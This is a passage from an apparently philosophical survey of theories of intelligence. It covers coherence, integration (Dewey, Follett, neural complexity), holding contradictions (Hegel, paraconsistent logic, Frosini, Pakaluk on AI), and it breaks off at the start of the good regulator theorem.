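Qiu and colleagues also consider whether maximising coherence would lead a system to adopt a conspiracy theory. They answer that a language model has learned from a vast amount of text, so most false theories fit badly with what it knows. The model acquired that knowledge by learning to predict text, not by maximising coherence. Their answer resembles Thagard's reply, with the training text in the place of observations, but it is weaker where the text repeats the same falsehood many times. They leave open whether the evidence in the text is enough to single out one best set of beliefs.

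### Minimising error with a simplicity penalty

If prediction supplies the knowledge, perhaps it also supplies the coherence. Training a learner only to minimise errors would not favour understanding over a lookup table, but researchers often add a penalty for complexity.

Suppose a learner has to add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99. A table of all 10,000 sums, at 8 bits each, takes up 80,000 bits. An addition program takes up far less space and makes no more errors, so the penalty favours the program. Unlike the table, it can also add larger numbers. This excludes Vieira's lookup table without any appeal to coherence.

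The two approaches may be even closer than this. Qiu and colleagues prove that maximising coherence, as they define it, is equivalent to preferring answers with a short description, which compression also rewards. They prove a worst-case guarantee, but this does not show that penalising long descriptions works better in practice than other penalties, and they have not tested the penalties against each other.

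A penalty on length isn't enough to produce the energy efficiency Vieira wants. The instruction "try every division and keep the best" is very short, but no computer could finish following it for a hundred beliefs. One would also have to penalise computing time. A designer could add that penalty, so Vieira's second principle doesn't require coherence either.

Coherence seems most useful when two successful theories conflict. Qiu and colleagues give the example of special relativity, which Einstein developed because the constant speed of light didn't fit the usual way of adding speeds. Someone who cares only about prediction can reply that his theory also predicted new observations correctly, but Einstein knew from the conflict where to look before anyone had made those observations.

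### Small minds and exact coherence

Measuring intelligence by coherence requires a score that can compare different minds. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest dividing the weight of the satisfied constraints by the total weight of all the constraints. The woman who rejects the sprinkler satisfies 9 of 11 points, or 82%. Someone with only two beliefs that support each other scores 100%. Using the total satisfied weight instead has the opposite fault, because a person could raise it by adding any number of false beliefs that support one another.

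The lookup table raises a similar problem. If all its answers are true, none of them conflict, but it lacks links by which one answer explains another. A defender of coherence therefore has to consider how many such links a mind has and how much they cover, as well as how few conflicts it contains.

Perfect coherence is also too strict a requirement. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checked language models' estimated beliefs against four coherence conditions. No model met all four in more than 0.206% of cases on any subject. This shows that a model can be useful without being exactly coherent. It doesn't show that the beliefs conflicted badly, because the test allowed almost no rounding error.

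*Are language models rational?* (2024) doubts that the usual reasons for demanding coherence apply to language models. The models learn from text by many people who disagree with one another, and it isn't clear that the models hold beliefs with any particular degree of confidence. People also hold conflicting beliefs, often because they have learned something new that doesn't yet fit with the rest of what they believe. If fewer conflicts always meant more intelligence, a student could become less intelligent by reading a good book that challenged her views.

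## Intelligence as the integration of difference

Suppose a student thinks competition makes companies work harder, and a book persuades her that it also makes them hide what they know from one another. She could restore coherence by deciding that one of these effects hardly matters, or she could keep both and use them to explain why airlines should compete on fares but share their accident reports. Someone who defines intelligence as the integration of difference would give her more credit for the second response.

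Integration keeps the differences between views and uses them, whereas coherence, as Thagard and Verbeurgt define it, sorts a fixed list of beliefs into accepted and rejected. If the list contains "the window should be open" and "the window should be shut", one of them normally has to be rejected. The two readers in the Harvard library avoided this choice by replacing both items with what they really wanted, which was fresh air for one and no draught for the other.

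Coherence gives no reason to prefer integration to other ways of making wishes compatible, so a defender of coherence can't treat integration as just a better route to coherence. The readers did end up with compatible wishes, but their wishes would have been just as compatible if one had talked the other out of wanting fresh air.

### Dewey on inquiry

The American philosopher John Dewey described a similar process in very general terms. In *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938), he identified reflective thought with inquiry, which he defined as "the controlled or directed transformation of an indeterminate situation" into a unified whole. *The Nature of Science* explains that a person in an indeterminate situation "quite literally, doesn't know what to do".

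One of Dewey's examples is a fire alarm in a crowded hall. His account applies to it roughly like this:

1. A woman hears the alarm. She may get out safely or the crowd may trample her, and she doesn't yet know what would help.
2. She looks for whatever is already settled, such as where the fire is and where the aisles and exits are. She also watches how the crowd is moving.
3. These facts suggest a plan, such as leaving by a side door.
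4. She checks the plan against the facts. If most of the crowd is heading for the same door, she looks for another.
5. She acts on the plan. If it works, the fire, the exits and the crowd have all had a place in a single course of action.

Dewey's definition of inquiry requires the final situation to be determinate in its "constituent distinctions and relations", so the facts stay distinct, and their differences become clearer as they form a whole.

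For Dewey, the situation includes the hall and the crowd as well as the woman's beliefs, and she can't resolve it by changing her mind. In *The Supremacy of Method*, a chapter from his 1929 Gifford Lectures, he argued that a purely mental operation can produce at most a feeling of certainty. If she persuaded herself that the alarm was a drill, her beliefs might fit together, but she would still be in a burning building.

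Dewey used the word "intelligence" a little differently from "inquiry". In *The Naturalization of Intelligence*, another chapter from the 1929 lectures, he called people intelligent for their capacity "to estimate the possibilities of a situation" and to act on the estimate. This includes choosing means and ends, and treating one event as a sign of another. Alone, this description is closer to prediction and control than to integration. But he also used "intelligence" for the directed operations that make up inquiry, which he thought take a situation "from internal discontinuity to coherency and organization". He therefore saw integration as a result of intelligence, though not quite as the meaning of the word.

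Dewey's talk of wholes puzzled many readers. Bertrand Russell objected in 1939 that he could not see how a situation could be smaller than the entire universe. Brown, in *The Concept of "Situation" in John Dewey's Logic and Philosophy of Science*, replies that a situation includes only what is relevant to some activity. A distant planet exerts a tiny gravitational pull on someone typing at a desk, but it isn't part of her situation unless, perhaps, she is writing about astrophysics.

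Dewey also seems to call every situation a whole, even an unresolved one, which makes it odd to describe a whole as the result of inquiry. Brown agrees with the philosopher Tom Burke that Dewey used "whole" in two senses. In the first, a situation is a whole because it has an overall quality, as a basketball game can be tense however badly it is going. The second is the unity that inquiry aims at, in which the activity runs smoothly again.

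### Follett's three ways of meeting conflict

Mary Parker Follett, the writer on management who told the library story, studied conflicts between people. Follett (1925), in *Constructive Conflict*, defined conflict simply as difference, without assuming that it was good or bad, and described three ways of dealing with it:

- Domination: one side wins. This is the easiest way at the time, but it doesn't usually last.
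- Compromise: each side gives up part of what it wants. Both still want the rest, so the conflict tends to return in another form.
- Integration: the parties find a solution in which both desires have a place and neither side sacrifices anything.

Follett thought compromise also encourages people to hide what they want. In a wage dispute in Massachusetts, the lowest-paid women in one industry earned about $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could seriously expect such a large raise at once, so the employers still did not know what the women thought they should get.

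Another of Follett's cases concerns a dairymen's cooperative that nearly broke up over who should unload milk cans first at a creamery. The creamery stood on a slope, and the farmers who came down the hill and those who came up it each thought they should go first. Domination would have meant giving one group priority, and a compromise might have let them take turns. Eventually they consulted someone Follett described as more or less a professional integrator. He suggested moving the platform so that both groups could unload at the same time, and they readily agreed.

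The farmers had considered only two possibilities, which Follett called being "bullied by an 'either-or'". To get past this, she advised people to bring the conflict into the open, find the real demand behind the stated one and break large demands into parts. At the creamery, each group demanded to go first, but it really needed to avoid waiting.

The two groups of farmers remained as different as before. *A Pragmatist Reading of Mary Parker Follett's Integrative Process* (Whipps, 2014) quotes Follett's earlier statement that differences must be "integrated, not annihilated, nor absorbed". Follett also listed words that people should not confuse with integration, including "fuse", "melt" and "assimilate".

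Follett would not have expected an intelligent person to have fewer conflicts than other people. She suggested judging people's development by what their conflicts are about. A man whose main daily struggle is whether to steal, for example, has not got very far. When people integrate one conflict, she thought, the next occurs "on a higher level". By this standard, a student who comes away from a challenging book with a new and better conflict has made progress. But the standard requires a way to rank conflicts, and Follett gave no rule for this beyond obvious cases like the man tempted to steal.

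Follett wrote about conflict and did not define intelligence, but she said that integration demands a high order of intelligence and, above all, inventiveness. She accepted that some conflicts cannot be integrated, as when two sons both want the family home. Whipps adds that Follett's method needs everyone to take part in good faith, and that it gives people with little power no way to challenge those who refuse. A mediator who fails to integrate two demands may therefore be as intelligent as one who succeeds.

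### The integrative complexity scale

The psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock began using a scale of integrative complexity in the 1970s to study how leaders reason in speeches and documents. Trained coders score each passage from 1 to 7. They look for differentiation, which means recognising more than one reasonable viewpoint or aspect of an issue, and integration, which means explaining how these connect.

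Here are three invented passages about the same question, with the scores they would probably receive:

- Score 1: "We should close the high street to cars. Traffic is ruining the town, and nobody sensible could disagree." The writer recognises only one side.
- Score 3: "Closing the high street to cars would make it safer for children. On the other hand, some of the shops depend on customers who drive." The writer recognises two considerations but doesn't relate them.
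- Score 5: "Closing the high street would make it safer for children, but some shops depend on customers who drive. Which matters more depends on the time of day. Most drivers shop in the morning, and most children walk through after school, so we should close it at three." The writer explains how the two considerations interact.

A passage scores 7 if it also sets out a general principle that organises several such connections. Even scores are for passages that only hint at the next level.

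Integration on this scale is broader than what Follett meant. A writer can also score 5 by explaining a trade-off, for example that each extra hour of closure makes children safer but costs the shops money, and then choosing a figure in between, which Follett would call a compromise.

The scale measures the structure of a passage, not whether it is right. If most children walk through in the morning, the passage about closing at three still scores 5. A wise but blunt answer can score 1, and a writer who learns to add phrases such as "it depends on" may score higher without thinking any better. A person's scores also vary with audience and stress. A score is therefore weak evidence of someone's general ability, and Suedfeld and Tetlock did not present the scale as a test of intelligence. It would take separate evidence to show whether people who reason this way make better decisions.

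### Neural complexity

Other researchers have tried to measure integration without relying on words. Their measures use statistical integration, a dependence among the parts of a system, measured in bits. Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns only a system's internal differences, not whether they form a whole. In *A measure for brain complexity*, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1994) proposed neural complexity, a single number intended to reflect both a system's differences and their integration. They had noticed that areas of the brain specialise in different tasks yet act together when an animal perceives or moves.

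It relies on mutual information, the number of bits someone learns about one group of units by seeing the state of another. Seeing one of two coins gives 1 bit of information about the other if they always land the same way up, and none if they land independently.

Suppose a system has four units, each of which is on half the time. One way of calculating its neural complexity is as follows:

1. Separate one unit from the other three and find the mutual information between them. Do this for each unit and take the average.
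2. Divide the four units into two groups of two, which one can do in three ways. Find the mutual information for each division and take the average.
3. Add the two averages.

The table gives results in bits for four systems. In the mixed system, A and B are independent, C is on only when A and B differ, and D copies A. The last column shows the mutual information across the weakest split, the one where it is lowest.

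| System | Average, one unit against three | Average, two against two | Neural complexity | Weakest split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two separate copied pairs | 1 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Mixed system | 1 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 1 |

With four copies, any group of units gives the same 1 bit of information about the rest. With two copied pairs, the amount depends on how the units are divided. Putting each pair in its own group gives 0 bits, because the pairs are independent. The other two even divisions split both pairs and give 2 bits each, so the average is 4/3 bits. Two copied pairs therefore score higher on average than four copies, even though the pairs are unconnected.

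This is a serious fault in a measure of integration, and it doesn't depend on the details of the calculation. Buzzi and Zambotti (2009), in *A probabilistic study of neural complexity*, weight the splits differently and get 0, 0.60, 0.67 and 0.73 bits for the four systems, in the same order. They prove that in this version the scores of independent systems add up. If a researcher treated the brains of two people who had never met as one system, its score would be the sum of the two brains' scores.

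The fourth row shows that a system can also score well without splitting into separate parts. Buzzi and Zambotti discuss its core, the three units A, B and C. Any two are independent, so you can't infer anything about C from A alone, but you can work out any unit from the other two. They see this as a simple combination of differentiation and integration, and it has the highest possible score among systems of three on-off units.

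Tononi and his colleagues say neural complexity is low when components are completely independent or completely dependent, so they intended four copies of one bit to score badly. The copies' score of 2 is not much lower than 2.33, but the description fits larger systems better. In Buzzi and Zambotti's version, any number of copies of one bit scores below 1, while the highest possible score grows in proportion to the number of units. They also show that large systems fall far short of that maximum if their units are interchangeable, so a large system needs units that play different roles to score very well.

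Simulations of brain networks have been less favourable. *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* (2016) reports that neural complexity kept rising as connections grew stronger and was highest when the whole network was synchronised, which leaves no specialisation. The paper also notes that nobody had shown that a higher score means a greater capacity to integrate information.

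It proposes another measure, based on how much the correlations between units vary. This gives 0 both to independent units and to units that all move in step. In simulated networks of 256 units in four modules, with an average of 24 links per unit, the score was highest when about 19 of each unit's links stayed inside its module and 5 led outside. The paper also compares brain scans with a simple model of how activity spreads along the brain's wiring. Activity in the resting human brain was close to the most complex that its wiring allows in the model. This fits the idea that brains balance specialisation against unity, but it doesn't show that people whose brains score higher are more intelligent.

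### Integrated information

Neural complexity averages over many splits, so it can be positive even when one split has no connection across it. A measure based on the weakest split instead gives two separate pairs 0 bits, as the table shows, because separating the pairs loses no information. Tononi later built a rule of this kind into integrated information theory. The full theory is based on how the parts of a system cause changes in one another, not just on how their states correlate, so the table only illustrates the rule.

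The weakest split has the opposite problem from neural complexity. It shows whether a system holds together but not how much variety the system contains. Its value is 1 bit for both the mixed system and the four copies, although the copies contain no difference to integrate. One could report both numbers, but would then have to decide how to weigh unity against variety.

Integrated information theory is about consciousness, not intelligence. Tononi's CV, published by the Italian university IUSS Pavia (2024), describes experiments in which he and his collaborators linked the loss of consciousness in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia to a breakdown in the integration of information. A person's integrated information would therefore fall every night, but few people would say that she becomes less intelligent. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch have also argued that a digital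 computer could behave just like a person without being conscious. On their view, a machine could be highly intelligent with almost no integrated information.

### Does integration need a purpose?

In the mixed system, C joins A and B by showing whether they differ, but the calculation includes no reason for wanting to know this. Critics can object that things can be joined in countless ways, and that only a purpose can determine which are good. A doctor who chose drugs partly by her patients' star signs would be combining medicine with astrology, perhaps without giving up any doctrine of either.

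The integrative complexity scale and the statistical measures can be applied without specifying a purpose, which helps to make them exact. But they can't distinguish useful integration from useless or harmful integration. For example, a passage in which a thief works out when the high street would be empty could score 5 on the integrative complexity scale.

For Follett, the purpose comes from what the parties want. Whipps cites the philosopher Scott Pratt's reading of her, in which a desire is a disposition towards a goal and not just a feeling. An integration is good if it satisfies the desires on both sides. But suppose two shopkeepers who keep undercutting each other agree to raise their prices together. Both get what they want, but their customers pay more. Follett could reply that the customers are parties to the conflict too, but then someone has to decide whose desires count before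 judging whether the solution is an integration.

Dewey looked for the purpose in the situation that started the inquiry. He called a result good if it "satisfies the conditions which induced the inquiry". Brown takes this to mean that the interrupted activity can continue, probably in a changed form. So the activity determines both which facts belong to the situation and when someone has resolved it. But an activity can run smoothly and still be bad. *John Dewey's View of Situations, Problems, Means and Ends*, which applies his theory to medical encounters, describes the terms "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory" as suggestive but "not easily clarified".

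Dewey saw part of this difficulty. He observed that physical science had changed factories in ways that could make a worker a mere attachment to a machine for several hours a day, without any matching growth in understanding. He thought intelligence should examine people's ends as well as their means. The purpose can then change during the inquiry, but whoever revises it still needs a reason to prefer the new one.

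The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who ranks unions without referring to a purpose. Prediction has a milder version of the same problem, since someone has to decide which questions matter. It is less clear that integration is just control. At the creamery, each group was trying to unload first, and they could not both succeed. If the adviser had only wanted to end the quarrel, he could have persuaded one group to give in. Moving the platform was better because it served an unstated wish that both groups shared.

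Someone who defines intelligence by results can reply that the adviser predicted what would satisfy the farmers and steered events towards it, which seems a fair description. On this description, integration is an especially difficult kind of prediction and control, in which one has to discover the goals as well as reach them. None of the definitions by results requires a system to discover goals, and Stockfish never has to, because its programmers gave it its goal.

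## Intelligence as the capacity to hold contradictions

Follett accepted that people cannot integrate every conflict. Even where a solution exists, people may have to think and act for years before they find it. Several writers have treated the ability to think and act in the meantime as a mark of a good mind, but they make different claims about contradiction, and one could accept any of these claims without the others. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel thought contradiction drives thought forward. The novelist F. Scott Fitzgerald thought a good mind can go on working while a contradiction remains. Frosini argues that anything intelligent enough must contradict itself.

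### Hegel on contradiction

In his *Science of Logic*, Hegel used "contradiction" much more broadly than most people do and called it "the root of all movement and vitality". His examples include father and son, each of whom is what he is only in relation to the other, and a moving object, which he thought was both here and not here at the same moment. *Reason and Revolution* (Marcuse, 1941) explains the idea as a conflict between what a thing essentially is and its current state. An acorn, for example, is not an oak, but it is the kind of thing that becomes one.

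Few of these examples would trouble a logician. Mathematicians describe a moving object by giving it one position at each instant, so it never has to be in two places at once. De Boer (2010), in *Hegel's Account of Contradiction in the Science of Logic Reconsidered*, argues that Hegel did not reject the law of non-contradiction for the natural sciences, and that his stranger remarks concern a method for examining concepts. Kant had thought that reason falls into contradiction when it speculates about the world as a whole, and Sacilotto (2021), in *To Come into Being*, gives a bolder reading of Hegel, in which he found contradiction in every object. This section's claim is about thinking, so it needs only de Boer's reading.

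The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hegel’s Dialectics* (2016) describes the method in three stages:

1. A thinker takes a concept to have a fixed meaning.
2. The concept proves one-sided and turns into its opposite.
3. A new concept unites the two. It cancels them as separate concepts but preserves them as parts of its own meaning.

The textbook example of Hegel's dialectic starts with pure Being. Because this concept has no content, it is no different from Nothing, and the passage from one to the other is Becoming. Many of Hegel's other arguments fit this pattern less well.

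In a proof by contradiction, someone who reaches an absurd result rejects a premise and may have nothing to put in its place. Hegel objected that an idea always fails in a particular way, which helps determine what should replace it. Piaget's child, who moved from conflicting judgements of height and width to a scheme that used both, is a good example. But many contradictions don't lead to a new idea. If a printed timetable lists a train at 9:00 and the website lists it at 9:15, the traveller needs to find out which is wrong.

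The philosopher Karl Popper made a more serious objection in 1940. He agreed that contradictions help knowledge grow, but argued that they do so only because people refuse to put up with them. Someone who happily accepted both sides would have no reason to look for a better theory. Hegel partly avoids this objection, because he wrote that contradiction "resolves itself" and treated holding a contradiction as a step towards something else. Popper's point still counts against the view that more tolerance of contradiction always means more intelligence.

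### Working while a conflict remains

In his 1936 essay "The Crack-Up", Fitzgerald wrote that the test of a first-rate intelligence is "the ability to hold two opposed ideas in the mind at the same time" and still function. His example was seeing that things are hopeless while being determined to change them. These attitudes are opposed but not strictly contradictory. A woman in a leaking boat can think she has a 2% chance of reaching the shore and row as hard as she can.

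Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can hold strictly contradictory beliefs. Tarnowski (2020), in *Is Having Contradictory Beliefs Possible*, traces the doubt to Aristotle, who argued that two such beliefs would be contrary properties of one mind, and that nothing can have contrary properties at the same time. Tarnowski follows the logician Jan Łukasiewicz and replies that the contradiction is between the things believed, which doesn't imply that the two states of believing exclude each other.

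Ruth Barcan Marcus defined a belief as a disposition to act as if something were so, and nobody can act as if it were both raining and not raining. Tarnowski answers that some of a person's behaviour can show one belief and some the opposite belief. A man might sincerely tell his neighbours that the ice on the pond is safe, but always walk round the pond himself.

Wilfrid Hodges made a narrower claim, that nobody can fully believe two things while knowing that they conflict. This is harder to deny, because it allows people to hold conflicting beliefs if they haven't noticed the conflict or have reservations about one side. Fitzgerald seems to have meant people who do notice. If Hodges is right, they must have reservations about at least one of their opposed ideas.

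Psychologists have studied a broader ability called dialectical thinking. In 1973 Klaus Riegel proposed that it forms a stage of development beyond Piaget's last. He thought Piaget put too much weight on equilibration, which removes conflicts, because mature adults learn to live with conflicts. In 1980 Michael Basseches listed 24 patterns of dialectical thinking and looked for them in interviews about education with students and teachers at an American college. The teachers used more of them than the students did. This fits Riegel's theory, but the teachers also had more practice discussing education. Critics such as Deirdre Kramer questioned whether such abilities require a new stage.

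Kaiping Peng and Richard Nisbett compared Chinese and American students in 1999. In one experiment, some students read about a single research finding and others read about two that seemed to conflict. Americans who read both found the more plausible one more believable than Americans who read only that one. Chinese students who read both found the less plausible one more believable than Chinese students who read only that one. Both groups reasoned poorly, since evidence against a claim should not make it more believable.

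Hugo Mercier and colleagues tested these ideas again in 2015 and found that Eastern and Western participants behaved similarly. The original studies also may not have measured acceptance of contradiction. Peng and Nisbett counted finding fault with both sides of a quarrel between a mother and her daughter as dialectical, but someone can do that without believing anything contradictory.

### Logic for conflicting records

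Anyone who reasons from contradictory information has to stop the contradiction from spreading. Classical logic can't do this, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a hospital's ward record lists Ms Hall as allergic to penicillin and its pharmacy record lists her as not allergic. A program that accepts both could reason like this:

1. Ms Hall is allergic.
2. Therefore Ms Hall is allergic or the hospital is on fire. (An "or" statement is true if either half is true.)
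3. Ms Hall is not allergic.
4. The first half of the "or" statement is false, so the hospital is on fire.

Classical logicians can accept this argument because its premises cannot all be true, so it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. But that guarantee is of little use to someone whose database already contains a mistake.

Logics that block such arguments are called paraconsistent. In the 1970s Nuel Belnap designed one for computers that answer questions using information from fallible sources. It gives each statement one of four values, depending on what those sources have reported about it.

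| Ward record | Pharmacy record | Value of "Ms Hall is allergic" |
|---|---|---|
| Allergic | Allergic, or no entry | True |
| Not allergic | Not allergic, or no entry | False |
| Allergic | Not allergic | Both |
| No entry | No entry | Neither |

The table leaves out cases that only swap the two records. "Not" turns "true" into "false" and "false" into "true", but leaves "both" and "neither" unchanged. The program may use a statement whose value is "true" or "both".

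In Ms Hall's case, "allergic" and "not allergic" each have the value "both", so the program can use either. It can also use "allergic or on fire", because a source supports the first half. But no source mentions a fire, so "the hospital is on fire" has the value "neither" and the program can't use it. Step 4 fails because support for "not allergic" no longer rules out "allergic".

Giving up step 4 has a drawback, because it is usually a good way to reason. A pharmacist who knows that a drug is in the cupboard or the fridge, and then finds that it isn't in the cupboard, will want to conclude that it's in the fridge. Belnap's rules don't allow that in general, since another record might list the drug in the cupboard. The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski had suggested a different remedy in 1948. Roughly, people may reason classically from what each source supplies but may not combine statements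 from different sources, so they lose some harmless conclusions that need two sources.

People can use a paraconsistent logic without believing that any contradictions are true. A few philosophers, including Graham Priest, believe that some are, but Ms Hall's records conflict because one of them is wrong. Her doctor can prescribe a different antibiotic now and order an allergy test later. This is close to the ability Fitzgerald admired, to hold two opposed ideas in mind and still function. Belnap's logic prevents the conflicting records from implying every other claim, but the doctor needs medical knowledge to see that another drug will work.

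### Contradiction or uncertainty?

The doctor could instead give the allergy a probability. Suppose that before reading the records she gives it a 50% chance, that each record is right 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If one record reports the allergy and the other denies it, she is still at 50%, as she would be with no records, so she can't tell Belnap's "both" from "neither" by the probability alone.

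A fuller set of probabilities preserves the difference between having conflicting records and having none. If she learns that the pharmacy record belongs to another patient, the ward record alone raises the probability of an allergy to 90%. If she had no records for this patient, the same discovery would not change the probability.

Assigning probabilities to two hypotheses is therefore different from holding a contradiction. The doctor can divide 100% between "allergic" and "not allergic" in any way, but she assigns zero probability to both being true. Much of what people praise as living with contradiction is probably this kind of uncertainty and the patience not to settle the question too early.

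Sensible beliefs that contradict each other can also become consistent when expressed as probabilities. Suppose a historian writes a book containing 100 independent claims and is 99% sure of each. She believes every claim, but she also believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere, and these beliefs can't all be true. Her probabilities are consistent, though, because being 99% sure of each claim leaves only a 37% chance that all 100 are right.

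Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom is a better example of working with a contradiction. In it, electrons circle the nucleus without losing energy, although the electromagnetic theory of the time implied that they would radiate their energy away and fall in. Bohr still used other parts of classical physics to calculate the orbits. Taken literally, these assumptions could not all be true, but the model predicted the main lines in hydrogen's spectrum very well.

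Bohr's position can be restated consistently as the claim that each theory is roughly right within certain limits, and that claim can be given a probability. But nobody in 1913 could say what the limits were, so physicists had to judge case by case which assumptions to use. A list of hypotheses with probabilities doesn't describe that skill. Probabilities also don't settle a conflict between wants, since someone torn between a job abroad and a sick parent at home may be quite certain of all the facts.

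### Frosini's theorem

A mind with enough skill or luck might avoid such conflicts altogether. Frosini argues that it could not avoid contradiction of another kind. He works with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule, and he needs these definitions:

- An observer assigns one state to the entity and one to its environment at every moment, choosing from two finite lists. One state on the entity's list is "absent".
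- The entity's intelligence, as before, is its lifetime in steps.
- An entity is contradictory if the observer sees the same pair of states at two moments and the entity then does different things.
- An environment is deterministic if the same pair of states always leads to the same next state of the environment.

Let k be the number of possible pairs. The theorem is that any entity with a finite lifetime, a deterministic environment and an intelligence greater than k must be contradictory.

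Suppose an observer sees a rabbit as still, running or absent, and a fox as near or far. There are six pairs, so k is 6. The rabbit lasts for eight moments, which gives it an intelligence of 7. The proof goes like this:

1. Eight moments share at most six pairs, so at least two moments look the same. Say that the rabbit is still and the fox is near at moments 2 and 6.
2. Suppose the rabbit is not contradictory. Since the environment is deterministic too, moment 7 must look like moment 3, moment 8 like moment 4, and so on.
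3. The same four moments then repeat for ever and the rabbit never disappears. But its lifetime is finite, so it must have reacted differently somewhere.

The proof is sound, but the contradiction is only in what the observer sees. Someone who could also see how tired the rabbit was might find its behaviour consistent. Frosini accepts this. Ludwig Wittgenstein's rejection of his own early philosophy might look contradictory to a casual observer, but not to an expert who knew his reasons.

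Frosini also argues that his definition covers logical contradiction. A program that searched an inconsistent theory for proofs would answer "true" to a question at one time and "false" at another. But the theorem guarantees only the broader kind of contradiction, and the rabbit need not have any beliefs.

The entity's disappearance may even count as the different reaction. In the example, moments 4 and 8 look the same, and the rabbit might behave identically in both but survive the first and be caught after the second. That difference is enough to make it contradictory. By the same definition, a light bulb that shines steadily for a thousand hours and then fails is also contradictory.

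Frosini answers such cases with the examples of a swinging pendulum and a tossed coin. A human observer can imagine smashing either one, and because it would do nothing to prevent this, she attributes no intelligence to it. The same reasoning rules out the bulb as intelligent, but it doesn't solve the problem with the rabbit.

An entity that repeated the same cycle forever would be an exception to the theorem, and its endless lifetime would make it more intelligent than anything else by Frosini's measure. He excludes it because real mechanisms break down and living things die. The assumption of a deterministic environment is harder to defend. An observer who can't see why the rabbit changes direction probably can't see why the fox does either, and in that case the theorem doesn't apply.

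Frosini also concludes that, in a deterministic environment, a sufficiently intelligent entity is unpredictable to its observer. This conclusion seems better supported and is a useful point about the limits of simple descriptions, but it provides little evidence about whether intelligent minds hold contradictions.

### Frosini's three experiments

Frosini also ran three computer experiments. In the first, a player chooses a strategy, a list of "up" and "down" guesses, before someone deals a shuffled pack. She wins if every rise and fall from one card to the next matches her list. Four cards have 24 possible orders. "Up, up, up" wins with one of them, while "up, down, up" wins with five, and no fixed list does better.

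With ten cards, the best fixed strategy wins 50,521 of the 3,628,800 orders, or about 1.4%. A player who wins with more orders than that must have changed strategy, which Frosini counts as contradictory because the observer sees no difference between one game and the next. But she doesn't know which order is coming, so she can't expect to beat the best fixed strategy by switching.

In the second experiment, 1,000 individuals each met the same 20 people and either cooperated or did not. If both sides cooperated, each got 2 points. If only one did, the cooperator lost 1 point and the other gained 1. If neither did, both got nothing. Frosini set the chance of changing stance before each meeting at about 3.4%, so that roughly half the individuals never changed. In all 100 runs of the simulation, the individual with the highest score had changed stance at least once.

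The scoring explains this result, so it supports contradiction less strongly than it seems to. If ten of the 20 people cooperate, everyone who never changes stance finishes with exactly 10 points, whichever stance they have. Those who change can finish higher or lower, depending on whom they happen to meet while holding each stance. Because there are about 500 of them, the luckiest is almost certain to come first, although on average they do no better than those who never change.

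The third experiment simulated investors over a week in which each day's share price determined the next day's. Investors in one group traded at random but had to buy or sell the same number of shares whenever a price recurred, while those in the other group could vary the number. The richest investor came from the free group in 29 of 50 tests and from the restricted group in none, leaving 21 ties.

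Frosini takes this as evidence that the highest profit often requires contradictory behaviour. But Frosini's observer doesn't look at an investor's bank balance, and so can call her contradictory even when her rule never changes. Suppose she starts with 10,000 in cash and ten shares, and always buys as many shares as she can at 900 and sells them all at 1,100. She buys 11 shares the first time. After selling, she has 23,200, so she buys 25 the next time the price is 900.

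### Can an AI contradict itself?

A language model contradicts itself under Frosini's definition whenever it gives different answers to the same question and the observer sees nothing that explains the change. In *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence*, a talk to the Pontifical Academy of St. Thomas Aquinas, Pakaluk (2026) argues that an AI cannot genuinely contradict itself.

Pakaluk thinks a genuine contradiction affects the person caught in it. He describes a Protestant who believes that Scripture alone is the rule of faith and then hears the objection that Scripture doesn't support this rule. The man may ignore the problem, defer to other people or spend years thinking it through, and his choice will affect his character. Pakaluk contrasts this with the logician Gottlob Frege, who learned from Bertrand Russell that his system was inconsistent. Frege was crushed, but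 he treated the contradiction as a fault in the system and felt no need to purify himself. Pakaluk thinks AI belongs to the same modern tradition as Frege, in which a contradiction is an engineering problem.

He gives six reasons. An AI can't see a contradiction as ugly or feel ashamed of it. It will assert one as a step in a discussion if the user wants it to. It can't be boastful, because it presents itself just as it senses itself. It has no life that a contradiction could spoil, only separate sessions. It aims at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), not at truth. Nothing makes it avoid contradictions, whereas a person who asserts one damages his own reason.

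Some of these reasons face factual objections. People also assert contradictions on request, and Pakaluk's own talk gives the example "Snow is white, and snow is not white." When researchers compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, the two often differ, which is at least something like boastfulness. Some systems keep memories from one session to the next. Developers also train models by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems, so predicting the next token isn't their only training objective, although a reward for correct answers is not the same as a love of truth.

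A coding agent may respond to a conflict between its report and the result, as when it reports that a program works, finds that it fails a test, and goes back to fix it. Pakaluk would presumably call this correction, not the kind of refutation that changes a person. His argument therefore rests mainly on what an AI lacks, such as shame and, above all, understanding. In the classical tradition, understanding means becoming one with what one knows. The argument gives readers who think an AI can understand things little independent reason to accept his conclusion. Even readers who agree with him can still ask how well an AI detects and repairs inconsistencies, which is a question about its performance.

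Pakaluk also doubts that an AI could refute its users the way Socrates refuted people in Athens, because Socrates was trying to bring them to something he already saw with deep conviction. But readers have discovered contradictions in their own views by reading Plato's dialogues, even though a book has no convictions.

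## Does good prediction bring a coherent model of the world?

A lookup table can't answer a question outside its list. To handle questions nobody foresaw, a system may need a world model, an internal structure that represents how its environment works. If strong performance always produced a coherent world model, definitions of intelligence based on results and those based on organisation would classify the same systems as intelligent, and the choice between them would matter much less.

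Several theorems seem to support the idea that good prediction brings a coherent model of the world, but several experiments seem to count against it. Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous", because researchers use it for anything from a program that generates video to a model of how actions change an environment.

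### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby gave the best-known argument that control requires a model. The title of their 1970 paper claims that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Conant and Ashby call a regulator, such as the helmsman steering against the wind, optimal if it leaves as little uncertainty as possible about the outcome. Their argument goes roughly like this:

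1. Suppose the helmsman sometimes responds to the same wind in two different ways, and the two responses leave the boat on different headings.
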